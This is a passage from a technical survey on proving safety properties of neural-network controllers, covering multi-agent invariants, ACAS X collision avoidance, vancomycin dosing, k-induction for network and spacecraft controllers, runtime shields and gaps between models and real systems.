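numbers. Four agents that move in a plane and have 16 memory units each need at least 72 numbers: 8 coordinates and 64 memory values. This total grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the number of pieces into which a closure check may have to cut the set can grow exponentially, as it does with the memory units of a single agent. The problem also gets harder for finite systems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a result that checking branching-time properties takes polynomial time in the size of a single agent's model, but is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components when several agents run together.

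### One set for each agent

A natural way to limit the cost is to give each agent its own set. Let zᵢ be the part of the joint state that belongs to agent i, such as its position and memory, and let Iᵢ be a set of values for zᵢ. We then check two things:

- In every initial state, each zᵢ lies in Iᵢ.
- For each agent i, if all the agents are in their sets before a step, agent i is in its own set after the step.

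Each agent's check assumes that the other agents are in their sets now, and shows that the agent will be in its own set at the next step. The argument isn't circular, because it doesn't assume anything about where the other agents will be next. If all the agents are in their sets at step t, the checks guarantee that they all will be at step t + 1, and by induction at every later step. The checks pass exactly when the combined set I₁ × … × Iₛ is closed, so once we have decided to use separate sets, checking each agent separately proves as much as checking the combined set directly.

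Suppose two agents have positions x₁ and x₂, which both start between −1 and 1. Each agent observes its own position and outputs aᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ), which equals xᵢ. The environment pushes each agent away from 0 if the other agent is on the same side:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ − 0.5aᵢ + 0.25xⱼ + wᵢ = 0.5xᵢ + 0.25xⱼ + wᵢ,

where j is the other agent and w₁ and w₂ may each be any number from −1 to 1. If both positions lie between −r and r, the next position of either agent is at most

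0.5r + 0.25r + 1 = 0.75r + 1

in size. This is at most r exactly when r ≥ 4, so a radius of 4 closes for both agents. The check for agent 1 involves only agent 1's network, because agent 2 affects it through its position and not through its action. If actions mattered too, we would have to include agent 2's network or allow for every action that it might take in I₂.

The radii can also differ, provided that r₁ ≥ 2 + 0.5r₂ for agent 1 and r₂ ≥ 2 + 0.5r₁ for agent 2. Radii of 6 and 8, for example, satisfy both conditions, but neither radius can be below 4.

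Checking each agent alone would give the wrong answer. With the other agent fixed at 0, a radius of 2 is enough. Raising the coupling from 0.25 to 0.5 doesn't change this radius, but the two agents together are no longer bounded. If w₁ and w₂ are both 1 at every step and the agents start at the same position, both positions rise by 1 per step forever.

### When the invariant must relate the agents

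Separate sets ignore which positions occur together. In the example with coupling 0.25, subtracting one agent's equation from the other's gives

x₁′ − x₂′ = 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + w₁ − w₂.

Suppose the agents must stay within 3 units of each other to keep a radio link. If |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 3 holds at one step, it also holds at the next, because the new difference is at most 0.75 + 2 = 2.75. We cannot prove this using a separate set for each agent. Each agent can get arbitrarily close to both 4 and −4, so the combined set must contain states where the agents are almost 8 apart, although the system never reaches them.

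Avoiding collisions raises the same problem. Separate sets for each robot can prove that two robots never collide only if the robots stay in different areas, for example if one always stays below the 5-metre mark and the other above the 6-metre mark. If both can visit the same place, even at different times, that place is in both sets, so the combined set includes a state with both robots there.

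For example, let one robot follow another along a corridor, with a gap of g metres between them. The leader advances by w metres per step, where w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the traffic. The follower observes the gap and advances by 0.5·ReLU(g − 2), so

g′ = g + w − 0.5·ReLU(g − 2).

If the gap g starts at 3, the set 2 ≤ g ≤ 4 is an inductive invariant, so the robots never collide. A separate set of positions for each robot couldn't prove this. Both robots can pass the 10-metre mark, so both sets would have to include it, and they wouldn't rule out both robots being there at once. The invariant limits the gap between the two positions without limiting either position, like the custom template for cruise control.

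Memory can make the relation more complicated. Suppose the follower reacts one step late, using a stored gap h that also starts at 3:

g′ = g + w − 0.5·ReLU(h − 2), and h′ = g.

Separate limits on g and h fail here, as they did for the water tank's delayed drain, so the invariant has to link the two gaps. The following conditions describe a closed set:

- 0.5 ≤ g ≤ 5
- 0.5 ≤ h ≤ 5
- −1.5 ≤ g − h ≤ 1

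The last condition limits how much the gap can have changed since the follower looked. If h is at least 2, the next gap is at least g − 0.5h + 1. Since g ≥ h − 1.5, this is at least 0.5h − 0.5, which is at least 0.5. If h is below 2, the follower does not move and the gap cannot shrink. So the robots stay at least half a metre apart.

In a plane, robots can also go round each other. Two square robots with sides parallel to the axes do not overlap if one is entirely left of, right of, above or below the other, so each pair has four safe arrangements. Four robots form six pairs, which gives up to 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and an invariant may need different conditions in each. The proof can instead give each pair its own set and check that each pair stays in its set as long as the other pairs stay in theirs. This is sound for the same reason as before, but the number of pairs grows with the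 square of the number of agents, from 21 for seven robots to 4,950 for a hundred.

### The Simple Spread experiment

Hosseini and colleagues ran only one experiment with several agents. It uses Simple Spread, a standard environment in which n agents should cover n landmarks in a plane without colliding. They tested two and four agents. Each agent has two recurrent layers of 8 units, observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and can move left, right, up or down, or stay still. The agents start anywhere in the square where both coordinates are between −1 and 1. The landmarks are at (±½, 0) for two agents and (±½, ±½) for four.

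Let p mean that agent 1 is within 0.1 of some landmark, adding the horizontal and vertical distances. For t from 0 to 9, the two properties are

ξₜ = □≤ᵗ ◇≤ᵗ p and χₜ = ◇≤ᵗ □≤ᵗ p.

The first requires that, at each step up to t, agent 1 is on a landmark or reaches one within the next t steps. The second requires agent 1 to reach a landmark within t steps and then stay on one for t more steps.

The running time grew almost exponentially with t. Both formulas extend up to 2t steps ahead, so at t = 9 they cover up to 18 steps, for which the recurrent layers alone can need 576 binary variables with two agents and 1,152 with four. Bound propagation settled none of the cases, so all of them needed the mixed-integer program.

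Hosseini and colleagues report that χₜ is true and ξₜ false for both team sizes, which is impossible. If χₜ is true, agent 1 arrives by step t and stays for at least t more steps, so it is on a landmark at step t. Step t is at most t steps away from each of the steps 0 to t, so ξₜ is also true. They may have swapped the labels, since they describe the two properties in the opposite order to the formulas. Even with the labels swapped, a "true" result would be surprising for small t. At t = 1, agent 1 would have to be on a landmark within two steps from every starting point, including the corners of the square.

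These results are not evidence about invariants for several agents, because both formulas are bounded and the program checked them by following all paths for a fixed number of steps. Both formulas also concern only agent 1, so even correct verdicts would not show that the agents avoid collisions or cover all the landmarks.

A later study of recurrent agents in teams, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses sampling instead of invariants. It counts a team as violating its requirements if at least one agent violates its own. It checks each agent separately and gives the team its worst agent's score. This avoids searching the joint state but can understate the risk. If each of two agents violates its requirements in 10% of its feasible histories, the team's score is 10%, although the chance that at least one agent does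 so could be as high as 20%. Requirements on single agents also miss some collisions, such as when two robots each make an acceptable move into the same empty space.

### Any number of agents

All the methods so far need to know how many agents there are. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* covers teams of every size at once, under three main assumptions:

- All agents are copies of one template and start in the same state. A neural network handles perception, and conventional rules determine which actions are available.
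- An agent's next state may depend on which actions the team performs, but not on who performs them or how many agents do.
- Specifications look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

To check a claim about any m agents in a team, it is enough to check agents 1 to m, because the agents are interchangeable. The method replaces all the others with a single "zero-one" agent, whose state records which individual states at least one of them occupies. It does not record how many of them occupy each state, because the second assumption makes the number irrelevant.

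The resulting abstract system can imitate every team with more than m agents, so a claim about every path holds for all team sizes exactly when it holds in the abstract system and in the team of m agents. A claim that some path exists is easier for larger teams to satisfy, because an extra agent can copy another. To verify such a claim, the method looks for a team large enough to imitate the abstract system for the required number of steps, then checks every team size from m up to that one.

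The experiment uses a game in which a colony needs a guard. Agents start with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting if somebody else is guarding. If nobody is guarding, every agent loses 3. The network has two hidden layers of four units. It takes an agent's health as input and outputs whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may then guard or rest.

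The table shows how long it took to check whether two chosen agents can both be alive after k steps. "No" means they cannot. The time limit was one hour.

| Team size | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s | 1.46 s (no) | 5.49 s (no) | 61.47 s (no) |
| 3 | 0.13 s | 0.30 s | 0.52 s | 133.28 s |
| 4 | 0.53 s | 1.19 s | 2.31 s | 4.28 s |
| 5 | 1.15 s | 3.41 s | 17.74 s | 95.83 s |
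| 6 | 5.09 s | 17.58 s | timeout | timeout |

The first two rows settle the question for every team size. Two agents can survive for two steps, but surviving for three to five steps takes at least three agents. The stronger claim that the agents survive on every path fails after one step, because all the volunteers may choose to rest, and everyone then loses 3 points.

A lasso can extend the positive result beyond five steps. If the network volunteers at 3 and at 4 points, three agents can take turns guarding, and their health then goes through the cycle

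(3, 3, 2) → (1, 4, 3) → (2, 2, 4) → (3, 3, 2).

They reach this cycle after two steps and can then survive forever.

The abstraction could also support invariants, although the study does not use it that way. The abstract system simulates larger teams for any number of steps, so an inductive invariant for it would prove that a property always holds for every team with more than m agents. In the guarding game with m = 2, the two chosen agents have 25 combinations of health values and the rest have 31 possible sets of values. This gives fewer than 1,000 abstract states, few enough to search exhaustively.

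Robots that must keep their distance are harder to fit into this framework because their next moves depend on where particular neighbours are, and the second assumption hides that information. Real-valued positions would also let the zero-one agent's set contain any number of different states.

### Replacing the networks with decision trees

Another way to reduce the computation is to replace the networks with simpler models before checking the system. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for drones that exchange messages. Three to seven drones search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid for up to 200 steps. At each step, a drone can send one of 128 message codes to other drones within 8 cells.

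A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 of the networks' decisions and trained one tree per drone to copy them. With five drones, the trees had about 1,800 tests each and chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of new cases. The program then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that computes the probabilities of events in random systems.

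The five-drone model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. It failed the other two requirements because the drones captured all the targets in only 43.8% of episodes, short of the required 50%, and did not specialise enough in different roles.

Farooq and Iqbal treat a collision as an event between two drones. They compute a collision probability for each pair and add the results, which gives a correct upper limit for the team if the pair probabilities are correct. For three drones, where a direct calculation was possible, the sum was 0.12% and the direct result was 0.10%. But each pair's behaviour also depends on the other drones, which the model describes with statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. The assumptions about other drones are therefore estimates, whereas in the decomposed proofs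 above each assumption about another agent is checked separately.

The errors in these estimates can add up. Farooq and Iqbal put the error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs of a seven-drone team. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, though they write that the total would still be well below it. For five drones, ten errors of that size would raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.1%.

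A proof about the trees is little evidence about the networks unless the two agree almost perfectly. At a disagreement rate of 2.1%, a drone's network disagrees with its tree about four times in 200 steps, and a single disagreement could cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit for the network's collision probability by adding 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the tree's probability. They acknowledge that this limit is useless, because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the limit below 1%, the network and the tree could disagree only about once in 29,000 decisions, and the test set contained only 20,000.

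The evidence that the safety results carry over to the networks therefore comes from simulation. In 10,000 episodes, the drones collided in 0.2% of cases when controlled by the networks and 0.3% when controlled by the trees. They captured all the targets in 48.2% of episodes with the networks and 43.8% with the trees. The collisions also refute the always-property that the drones never collide, so no invariant can prove it for these networks.

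Trees could still help to prove always-properties for other networks. Each path through a tree ends in an action and defines a region of inputs where the tree chooses that action. If a verifier proved that the network chooses the same action as the tree throughout each region, the tree would be a bridge predicate, and a proof about the tree would also hold for the network. Where the tree and the network disagree, the tree could list several possible actions, and the proof would have to cover all of them.

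The drones' 128 message codes make such an analysis possible. Agents built on large language models do not fit these definitions because, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* explains, they generate their plans at random, in natural language and in response to events. No one has a piecewise-linear description of that process that a solver could check.

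## Case studies: collision avoidance, drug dosing and network control

Small neural networks that do one well-defined job are easier to analyse than language models. Researchers have tried to prove that certain properties always hold for networks that advise pilots, set antibiotic doses and control the flow of internet traffic.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, divide the work into two steps:

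1. Prove that a whole family of controllers is safe. A "control envelope" defines the family by listing the permitted actions in each state, and the proof includes an invariant I that no permitted action can leave.
2. Check that in every state in I, the network's action is one of the permitted ones.

If both steps succeed, the network belongs to the family and the system stays in I forever. The first step doesn't involve a neural network, so one proof covers every network trained later. The second step considers only the network's inputs and outputs, not the physics. The envelope is a bridge predicate, as in Zhou and Tripakis's method, but it comes from control theory rather than an automatic search.

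Teuber and colleagues explain the method with a car that approaches another, which drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, v the speed at which it is closing and B the strongest possible braking. Full braking removes the speed v over a distance of v²/(2B), so the invariant is

p > v²/(2B).

Full braking keeps p − v²/(2B) constant, so the envelope always permits it. The envelope permits any other action only if the gap stays positive and still exceeds the braking distance at the next decision, at most 0.1 seconds later. The printed invariant also includes p = v²/(2B), but full braking from there ends with the cars just touching. The proof uses the differential equations of motion directly, so it also covers the time between decisions.

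Conditions like this one contain squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The study's tool, N³V, replaces each non-linear condition with piecewise-linear bounds and passes the resulting queries to an existing verifier. Each possible violation comes with a region where the network follows a single linear formula. N³V substitutes that formula into the original condition and checks it exactly, which removes false alarms.

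A car controller with four hidden layers of 64 ReLUs failed this check. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, and some of these caused crashes. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the failing regions. After two rounds, violations remained only at gaps below 0.08 units, where an emergency brake can take over. N³V certified the controller as safe at all other gaps in 124 seconds. Only one of the four fixed-horizon tools they tried on this problem proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car stays safe for 0.1 seconds when it starts from 0.009% of the states.

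The main case study concerns networks for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. Each network chooses one of nine advisories to the pilot, such as "do not climb". Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. The aircraft should never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. (The paper prints "or" instead of "and".) The envelope and its invariant come from an earlier proof by other researchers. The check covered relative heights up to 8,000 feet and times to a possible collision from 6 to 40 seconds, with the other aircraft in level flight.

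| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
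| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

The networks therefore did not pass. Leaving the envelope does not always cause a collision, but Teuber and colleagues give a concrete example of a near-collision for each of the six failures. In one, the pilot is climbing on the network's advice when the next advisory reverses the direction, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

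The two "safe" results do not prove safety over unlimited time either. The induction runs over successive decisions, and the next advisory after "do not climb" may switch control to a network that failed. The check also left out the advisory "clear of conflict". When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, even a partial search found violations for these two networks too.

They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, with each gust drawn uniformly at random. The airship flew 30,000 steps without a crash. N³V then ran for 4.1 hours and found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input range, because certain sequences of gusts could cause a crash. Such sequences are extremely rare under random draws, so the test flight did not reveal the problem.

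### Antibiotic dosing

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections, and too much can damage the kidneys. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that a neural network that sets the doses never raises the blood concentration above a limit C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

Their model treats the body as a single volume V. A dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

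C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. This curve rises to a single peak and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the curves for all doses so far.

The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs. Every 12 hours it receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The proof needs only one main fact about it: for every concentration c from 0 to C_safe,

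c + (peak of the new dose's curve) ≤ C_safe.

For example, if the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. The time of the peak depends only on kₐ and kₑ, so its height is proportional to the dose. The condition is therefore linear, and the network verifier Marabou can check it.

The rest of the proof is an induction over doses. Each dose peaks by the time the patient takes the next one, so when a new dose is taken, the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling. The total therefore never exceeds c plus the new dose's peak, and that sum is at most C_safe. At the next dose the concentration is again between 0 and C_safe, and the argument repeats. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has verified this induction. The paper gives no running times.

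The guarantee covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C and a white blood cell count within a set range. It assumes that kₐ, kₑ and V are known and constant, that the measured concentration is exact and that every dose is on time. Within 1% of the limit, the verified condition only requires the dose to be below a small number ε. The proof treats doses this small as zero, so a real dispenser would have to withhold them.

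The total concentration in the formal statement includes only the doses that the network gives, so the theorem describes the true concentration only for patients who start with no drug in their blood. Adding the initial amount to the total fixes this, and the same induction works because that amount only falls with time. Elimination in this model is proportional to concentration, so the sum of curves is exact and provides no safety margin, although Sirman and colleagues call it an overestimate.

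Finally, Marabou's result is an unchecked assumption in the Rocq proof. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

### Internet traffic and spacecraft

An earlier tool, whiRL 2.0, used k-induction, which checks k consecutive steps from arbitrary states. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied the tool to three controllers for computer networks.

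One of them, Aurora, decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its neural network has 30 inputs, which describe the effects of the last ten decisions, and one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. The environment is non-deterministic because other traffic can affect each new measurement. Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties:

- If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. The proof used k = 2 and took a few seconds.
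- If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The proof used k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

For the second property, the solver showed that under poor conditions, any five consecutive decisions include at least one decrease. This bound is stronger than a guarantee that a decrease eventually happens.

Aurora should also never lower its rate when conditions are excellent, but earlier work had shown that it sometimes does. Amir and colleagues therefore searched for a limit on the size of the decrease. The user specifies which inputs count as excellent, and whiRL 2.0 runs a binary search over possible limits, using a verifier to check whether any of these inputs causes a larger decrease. The search takes a few seconds. They call the result an invariant, but it needs no closure check because it holds for every specified input, whatever happened before.

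Another safety proof covers Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video. It shows that after a history of slow downloads, Pensieve lowers the resolution before the video ends. The proof took about 20 minutes with k = 1 and assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

DeepRM assigns computing jobs to machines. A proof showed that when its queue contains identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even if no machine is free. Earlier work had found only individual examples of this fault.

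Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, later used k-induction for a spacecraft that has to dock with another. The original controller had two hidden layers of 256 units. Verification was slow, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples for every k they tried. They trained a new one with 20 ReLUs per layer and rewards that favour direct routes. For positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis, they proved that within k steps

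either the distance |x| + |y| or the speed |vₓ| + |v_y| falls by more than a fixed ε.

The proof split the states into 71 regions, with k between 1 and 12. Each region took 194 seconds on average, or about 3.8 hours in total.

Since the speed can't fall below zero, the distance has to fall at some point. But the craft could then move away again, so this does not prove that it docks. Mandal and colleagues leave that proof to future work. Their argument also requires the condition to hold at every state on the path, but they check it only for states within the given ranges and do not show that the craft stays within them. An invariant would show this, and the neural certificates for docking described earlier include one.

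### Using an invariant as a shield

An invariant can also keep a system safe when its neural controller has not been proved safe. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) build a simple program that imitates the network, then find an invariant for the system under the program's control. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program outputs −12.05η − 5.87ω. While the system runs, a "shield" predicts the state that the network's next action would lead to. The shield allows the action if that state lies in the invariant and otherwise uses the program's action. Both choices keep the system in the invariant, so the induction works without any proof about the network.

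The printed procedure predicts only one next state, which is not enough in an uncertain environment. In example A, suppose a new network outputs a push u, so that x′ = x − 0.5u + w, and the two original agents serve as the simple program. If the shield checks only w = 0, it accepts the push u = 0 at x = 2, because x stays at 2. But w may be 1, which takes x to 3. The shield has to check every possible w and allow u only if |x − 0.5u| ≤ 1. At x = 2, this means a push between 2 and 6.

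Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 systems, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven systems, the unprotected network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the shield prevented every failure. The table shows four of those eight.

| System | State variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Time to build the program and invariant |
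|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 998 s |
| Line of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 1,217 s |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 618 s |

The main advantage of a shield over a proof of the network itself is that the shield treats the network as a black box, so the network can be large or even faulty. Some tests used networks with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 units, compared with 270 ReLUs in each of the collision avoidance networks. A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pole on the cart 0.15 metres longer, building a new shield took 239 seconds, whereas training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. The simple program could also control the system without the network, but it performs worse. The cart-pole took about 1,913 steps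 to settle under the program and 681 under the shielded network.

A shield must read the state accurately and predict correctly at every step, while a proof about the network needs no such computation at run time. A failed proof can also reveal faults before anyone uses the system. The two approaches can work together. In the car example, N³V's list of failing regions shows where the emergency brake is needed.

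A shield, also called a safety filter, can work only where some safe action exists. Ye and colleagues therefore describe the controlled invariant sets they compute as a key tool for designing safety filters.

### When the real system differs from the model

All these guarantees concern a mathematical model, so the real system can fail even if the proof is correct. In example A, the interval [−2, 2] is closed because w lies between −1 and 1. If w can range from −1.2 to 1.2 in the real system, x can go from 2 to 2.2, and the interval is no longer closed. The property |x| ≤ 2 is also false, because x can go from 1 to 1.7 and then to 2.05.

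The usual reply is to widen the non-determinism in the model, which weakens the guarantee. With w between −1.2 and 1.2, closure requires 0.5c + 1.2 ≤ c, so the smallest closed interval is [−2.4, 2.4].

The car model shows the same trade-off. In this model the car in front never changes speed, so any gap above zero is safe when both cars are equally fast. If instead both drove at 30 metres per second and the car in front could brake as hard as the one behind, the gap would have to exceed 3 metres, because the car behind may travel that far before its next decision.

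Widening the model can also make a proof impossible, as it did for the two collision avoidance networks that had passed. No proof can show that the chosen range is wide enough, because that is a matter of measurement. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the limits of the disturbance by fitting a normal distribution, but a normal distribution has no limits, so a larger disturbance remains possible wherever they cut it off. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the envelope method to highway driving and examines the gap between its model and a driving simulator, though a real road could differ from both.

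A model can have the wrong form, which a wider range for one number would not fix. *Vancomycert* models oral doses, although doctors treat severe infections with intravenous vancomycin because the gut absorbs very little of it. Even a model with the right form may use the wrong constants for a patient. If the true volume V is 20% smaller than the assumed one, the concentration peaks 25% higher after every dose, so the largest first dose that the check permits would take it 25% above the limit. The designer could verify the network for the smallest plausible volume, but the permitted doses would then be 20% lower for everyone, and some patients might receive too little.

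A related problem is that the model may only approximate the system's dynamics. Zhu and colleagues compute each step as if the rates of change stayed constant for 0.01 seconds, and they warn that this can be a poor approximation for highly non-linear systems. One solution is to model the largest possible error as a disturbance, as described for the cart and pole, which requires an invariant with some slack. Another is to reason about the differential equations directly, as Teuber and colleagues do. This avoids the error but requires a separate proof for each type of system and a verifier that can handle polynomial conditions. A neural network that corrects the physical model, as in Ye and colleagues' systems, can make it more accurate, but a guarantee for the real system still requires a limit on the remaining error.

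Rounding causes a further mismatch, because most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. In the common 64-bit number format, a computer working from left to right gets 0 for 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ but 1 for 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) analyses sums of this kind and notes that neural networks have the same problem. According to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), verification that neglects such errors is unsound, and people can systematically exploit this. Software can enforce a fixed order of operations, but *TAO* (2025) points out that this slows computation and takes engineering effort.

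The non-determinism can also include rounding errors. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the envelope method to small errors in sensing, computation and actuation. In example A, an error of up to 0.001 in each step widens the smallest closed interval to [−2.002, 2.002]. The proof of |x| ≤ 2 therefore fails, though the proof of |x| ≤ 2.1 still holds.

Shields have this problem too, since their calculations involve rounding. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) proposes accepting a computed action only if a separate check confirms that it satisfies the exact safety condition. The check adds computation at every step.

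Sensor errors can be much larger than rounding errors. If the agents in example A observe x with an error of up to 0.2, the smallest closed interval is [−2.2, 2.2]. Even small observation errors left most of Bacci and colleagues' cruise-control agents without a proof. If a sensor breaks and always reads 0, the agents in example A do nothing and x can grow without limit, so enlarging the interval doesn't help. The designer then has to add a second sensor or a safe way to shut the system down, and include it in the model and the proof.

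Finally, the safety property may not cover every harm to the patient. A controller that never gives vancomycin keeps the concentration below the limit, but the patient may die of the infection. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they trained it only to show that a network can meet the safety condition. A designer could add a minimum concentration that the drug must reach and then maintain. This would require a proof of progress as well as an invariant, and the two limits may conflict. If a patient absorbs the drug quickly and eliminates half of it every four hours, the concentration falls about eightfold between doses 12 hours apart. No doses on that schedule could keep it between 10 and 20, so the hospital would have to give the drug more often.
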